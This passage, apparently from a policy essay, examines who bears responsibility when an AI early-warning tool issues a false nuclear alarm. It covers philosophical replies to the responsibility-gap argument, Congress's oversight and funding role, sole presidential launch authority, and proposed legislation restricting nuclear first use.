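Keeping a human in the loop only partly solves the problem. Sparrow gives the example of a fighter pilot who decides to shoot after a computer has labeled another aircraft as an enemy. The pilot makes the final decision but relies on the computer's classification, just as the president relies on the warning tool. It is hard to blame either for trusting a result they had no time to check.

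Several philosophers reject the argument. Himmelreich's *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) says the argument wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether an autonomous weapon causes harm. A commander who can't predict each shot can still decide whether, where and when to use the weapon. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* finds the answer in the military chain of command, which already distributes responsibility among people who give orders and people who act on them. Robillard's *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017) goes further and says there are no killer robots, "just us".

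Lawyers have also dealt with similar problems. IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses the legal scholar Neha Jain's work on doctrines for cases in which one person acts through another. A senior official could even agree in advance to answer for whatever a machine does. That would guarantee someone was accountable, but it could become the empty ritual that Thompson describes.

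Simpson and Müller (2016), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of autonomous weapons by arguing that responsibility is not the crucial moral question. Their point also applies to nuclear warning, where a tool with a high false-alarm rate would be unacceptable however many officials had accepted responsibility for it.

The replies to Sparrow seem right about the warning tool, because it has no aims of its own and people chose its data, its place in the conference and the displays it replaced. Braham and van Hees distinguish a responsibility void, in which nobody is responsible for the outcome, from fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different parts of it. This case fits the second description well. The supplier is responsible for linking the sensors and the commander for removing the displays, but no one is responsible for the whole war.

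There would be a real void in responsibility only if everyone had behaved well. If the testers had been thorough, the crews had kept their displays, and a rare event had still misled everyone, there might be nobody to blame. But the official who approved the tool would have accepted some risk of a false alarm, and would still have to explain why that risk was worth taking.

### Legislators who fund without asking

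Members of Congress are the easiest people to overlook in the false-warning case because they acted early and as part of a large group. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* lists legislatures' failure to deal with pressing problems as an example of a group wrong, along with wars and toxic spills.

A member of Congress could offer all three excuses that Thompson doubts. The member could say that the bill would have passed anyway, that they didn't know about the fault, and that voting against the tool, which was one line in a defense bill worth more than a trillion dollars, would have meant voting against soldiers' pay too.

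The last excuse is fairly good for the vote itself, but members can also ask for the test report, write to the secretary or offer an amendment. These actions take little effort, and a member on the relevant committee has staff to help. Failing to ask for the report seems minor for an ordinary member who had no reason to suspect a problem. It is much more serious for the leaders of a Strategic Forces subcommittee, whose job includes asking, and worse still if they avoided the report so that they could later say they hadn't known.

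Secrecy makes it difficult for voters to judge this. In September 2026 Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, said that the department was increasing the nuclear options available to the president. Klippenstein (2026) reported in *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* that senators had received a closed briefing that month and that nobody in Congress had publicly mentioned the disclosure. The senators' silence doesn't prove indifference, because they may have asked hard questions in the briefing, but voters can't tell whether a particular senator objected.

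Members can sometimes object publicly without revealing secrets. *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Senators Ed Markey and Jeff Merkley called on Hegseth in November to drop plans involving tactical nuclear weapons. A committee could make such objections easier by publishing the number of nuclear warning tools whose tests it had reviewed, without naming the tools or their faults.

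### Whether the president should decide alone

In November 2017, during a crisis with North Korea, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee held a hearing on the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons. It was the first hearing on the subject by either chamber's foreign affairs committee since 1976, according to the committee's *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2019).

Robert Kehler, a retired general and former head of Strategic Command, testified that officers must refuse an illegal order, including a nuclear one. He said that if he had doubted an order's legality, he would have replied that he had a question and was not ready to proceed. When a senator asked what would happen then, Kehler said he didn't know exactly. Brian McKeon, a former Pentagon official, thought the president could replace the commander or the defense secretary, but that the country would have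 a constitutional crisis.

This safeguard would have done little in the false-warning case. Kehler explained that lawyers review the prepared options for responding to an attack long before anyone needs them. The president would therefore have chosen a plan that was lawful if the attack was real. The mistake was factual, and a lawyer in the conference would have seen the same 97 percent figure.

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, distinguished between two situations. In one, the military wakes the president with a warning, and the president has minutes to decide. In the other, the president wakes the military and asks for a strike, and many people would have time to question the request. In the first situation, those people would already be presenting options. A false warning would create the first situation, where extra approvals are hardest to fit in.

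Senator Tom Udall asked about requiring a second person to agree to a first strike. Air Force rules already prevent any one person from launching a weapon, and the president is the only exception in the chain of command. Udall suggested the vice president, who would be a stronger check than the defense secretary in one respect, because the president can't fire the vice president. McKeon and the other two witnesses doubted that this was wise.

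Their caution came partly from what Feaver called the "always/never dilemma". Nuclear forces must always work when the president validly orders their use, and must never work otherwise. Suppose a second official had to approve any strike the president ordered, and each would wrongly favor a strike after 20 percent of serious false warnings. If their judgments were independent, the chance of a mistaken strike would fall from 20 percent to 4 percent. If both read the same AI report, and the official agreed with 80 percent of the president's mistakes, the chance would fall only to 16 percent. In a real attack, if each would independently approve a justified response 95 percent of the time, requiring both to approve would raise the chance of no response from 5 percent to almost 10.

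A second official is therefore most useful if they get different evidence from the first. For example, they could watch the direct sensor displays before seeing the AI tool's conclusion.

The case for a single decision-maker also rests on deterrence and democracy. An enemy that expected American officials to argue might be tempted to strike first, and allies who doubted American promises might build their own nuclear weapons. Senator Marco Rubio added that voters, who do not choose the defense secretary or the generals, know they are choosing someone to hold this power when they elect a president.

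The worry about allies persists. In September 2026 Senators Mark Kelly and Thom Tillis proposed the *Reaffirming Extended Nuclear Deterrence Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which ties the credibility of American protection to the country's "capability and resolve". Opponents of limits on the president can cite that wording. But the bill also praises sustained consultation with allies, and a president who must consult before striking first might reassure some of them.

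### Requiring Congress's consent

Markey had a bill before the Senate in 2017 to require Congress's approval for a nuclear first strike. The latest version in the U.S. Senate, the *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), would deny funds for such a strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorized the strike. Six senators, none of them Republican, joined Markey when he introduced it. Markey also tried to add the restriction to the fiscal 2026 defense authorization bill through an amendment titled *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (U.S. Senate, 2025). Representative Ted Lieu introduced a House version, and the bill tracker wtfvote.us (2025) lists its latest action as referral to committee.

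The definition of first use in Markey's bill matters a great deal for AI. A strike counts as first use unless the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs have already confirmed to the president that "there has been a nuclear strike" on the United States or certain allies. This most naturally means that a weapon must already have exploded. On that reading, the president in the false-warning case would have had to wait, and the mistake would have become obvious when nothing landed.

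The same reading would stop the president from responding to a real attack until the first warheads arrived. Supporters can again point to the submarines, but critics would say leaving the land-based missiles exposed invites an attack.

If "strike" includes missiles in flight, the bill offers much less protection. The secretary and the chairman could confirm the false attack in good faith because they trusted the same tool. Congress could fix this by stating whether a warhead must explode before an attack counts as a strike, and by requiring evidence that doesn't depend on a single tool.

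Under either reading, the bill would have the clear benefit of giving officers a definite rule for refusing a first strike ordered without a declaration of war. At present, an officer would have to judge whether the strike was necessary and proportionate, and the witnesses in 2017 couldn't state a precise legal standard for that judgment.

Events in 2026 have made the dispute less theoretical. In February, President Trump ordered an attack on Iran without Congress's approval (Mascaro, 2026, *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran*). In June, both chambers voted to end the conflict, according to *Senate joins House in rebuke of Trump over his war in Iran* (Murray, 2026). Finucane and Bridgeman wrote in July that the president had defied Congress and that Congress needed to act more firmly (2026, *How Congress Can End Trump's Iran War and Prevent the Next One*). By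 late October, more than 200 groups were asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran, according to *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran* (Common Dreams, 2026).

This history supports both sides. It suggests that presidents won't reliably ask for consent unless a law requires it, but also that a president might ignore such a law. A nuclear strike would be over long before Congress could respond.

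### Whether a larger role for Congress improves accountability

Supporters of a larger congressional role argue that a vote creates a public record. Members who had to authorize a nuclear first strike would have to explain their votes, and would have a strong reason to ask where the intelligence came from and how much of it software produced. Under sole authority, a member can criticize the president's decision afterwards without having taken a position. *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* (Cassidy and Swick, 2026) makes a broader case for stronger supervision of the department.

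Opponents reply that sharing the decision would let everyone avoid blame. The president could say Congress approved the strike, and members could say they had relied on intelligence the president gave them. Opponents argue that if one person decides, voters at least know whom to vote out.

The 2002 vote to authorize war in Iraq gives some support to each argument. Voters held a yes vote against several presidential candidates for years, so being on record mattered. But many members who had voted yes blamed faulty intelligence, and the administration pointed out that Congress had seen much of the same intelligence.

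Thompson's work suggests a way to settle part of this disagreement. Adding people to a decision helps if each has a precise duty, but makes responsibility harder to assign if they all share the same one. Congress could decide whether the country may start a nuclear war, named officials could confirm whether an attack was real, and the president could choose the response. After a disaster, investigators could ask which of these questions someone had answered wrongly.

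A vote on first use would probably improve accountability in a slow crisis, when members have days to examine the evidence, but it can do almost nothing in the eight minutes after a warning. Congress mainly influences that decision years earlier, when it funds the tool and reads the test results.

### Duties that officials cannot hand to someone else

If the president is to hold sole authority over nuclear weapons, the president must personally judge whether to use them. The argument that this decision should belong to an elected official fails if the president simply accepts whatever a program or an adviser recommends. The president must also prepare by understanding the briefings that staff write, learning how the warning tools fail, and taking part in drills that include false alarms.

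Supporters of sole authority disagree about emergencies. President Eisenhower secretly gave some commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. This helped ensure the forces would always work, but it weakened the claim that only an elected leader would decide. Giving software such permission would mean abandoning that claim altogether.

If Congress shares the authority, members must vote on the particular war and on the use of nuclear weapons in it. A standing law that let the president choose the enemy and the timing would return the decision to one person while giving Congress a share of the blame. A second official would also have to examine the evidence, because confirming only that the order came from the president would not assess whether the attack was real.

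Some duties remain the same under either system. The secretary can ask experts to study a warning tool, but must know which faults they found before signing the approval. The commander of Strategic Command can't leave launch crews to resolve doubts about an order. Kehler, who worked in a missile launch center early in his career, testified that he had no way of knowing there whether a target was legal. He relied on the people above him to have checked.
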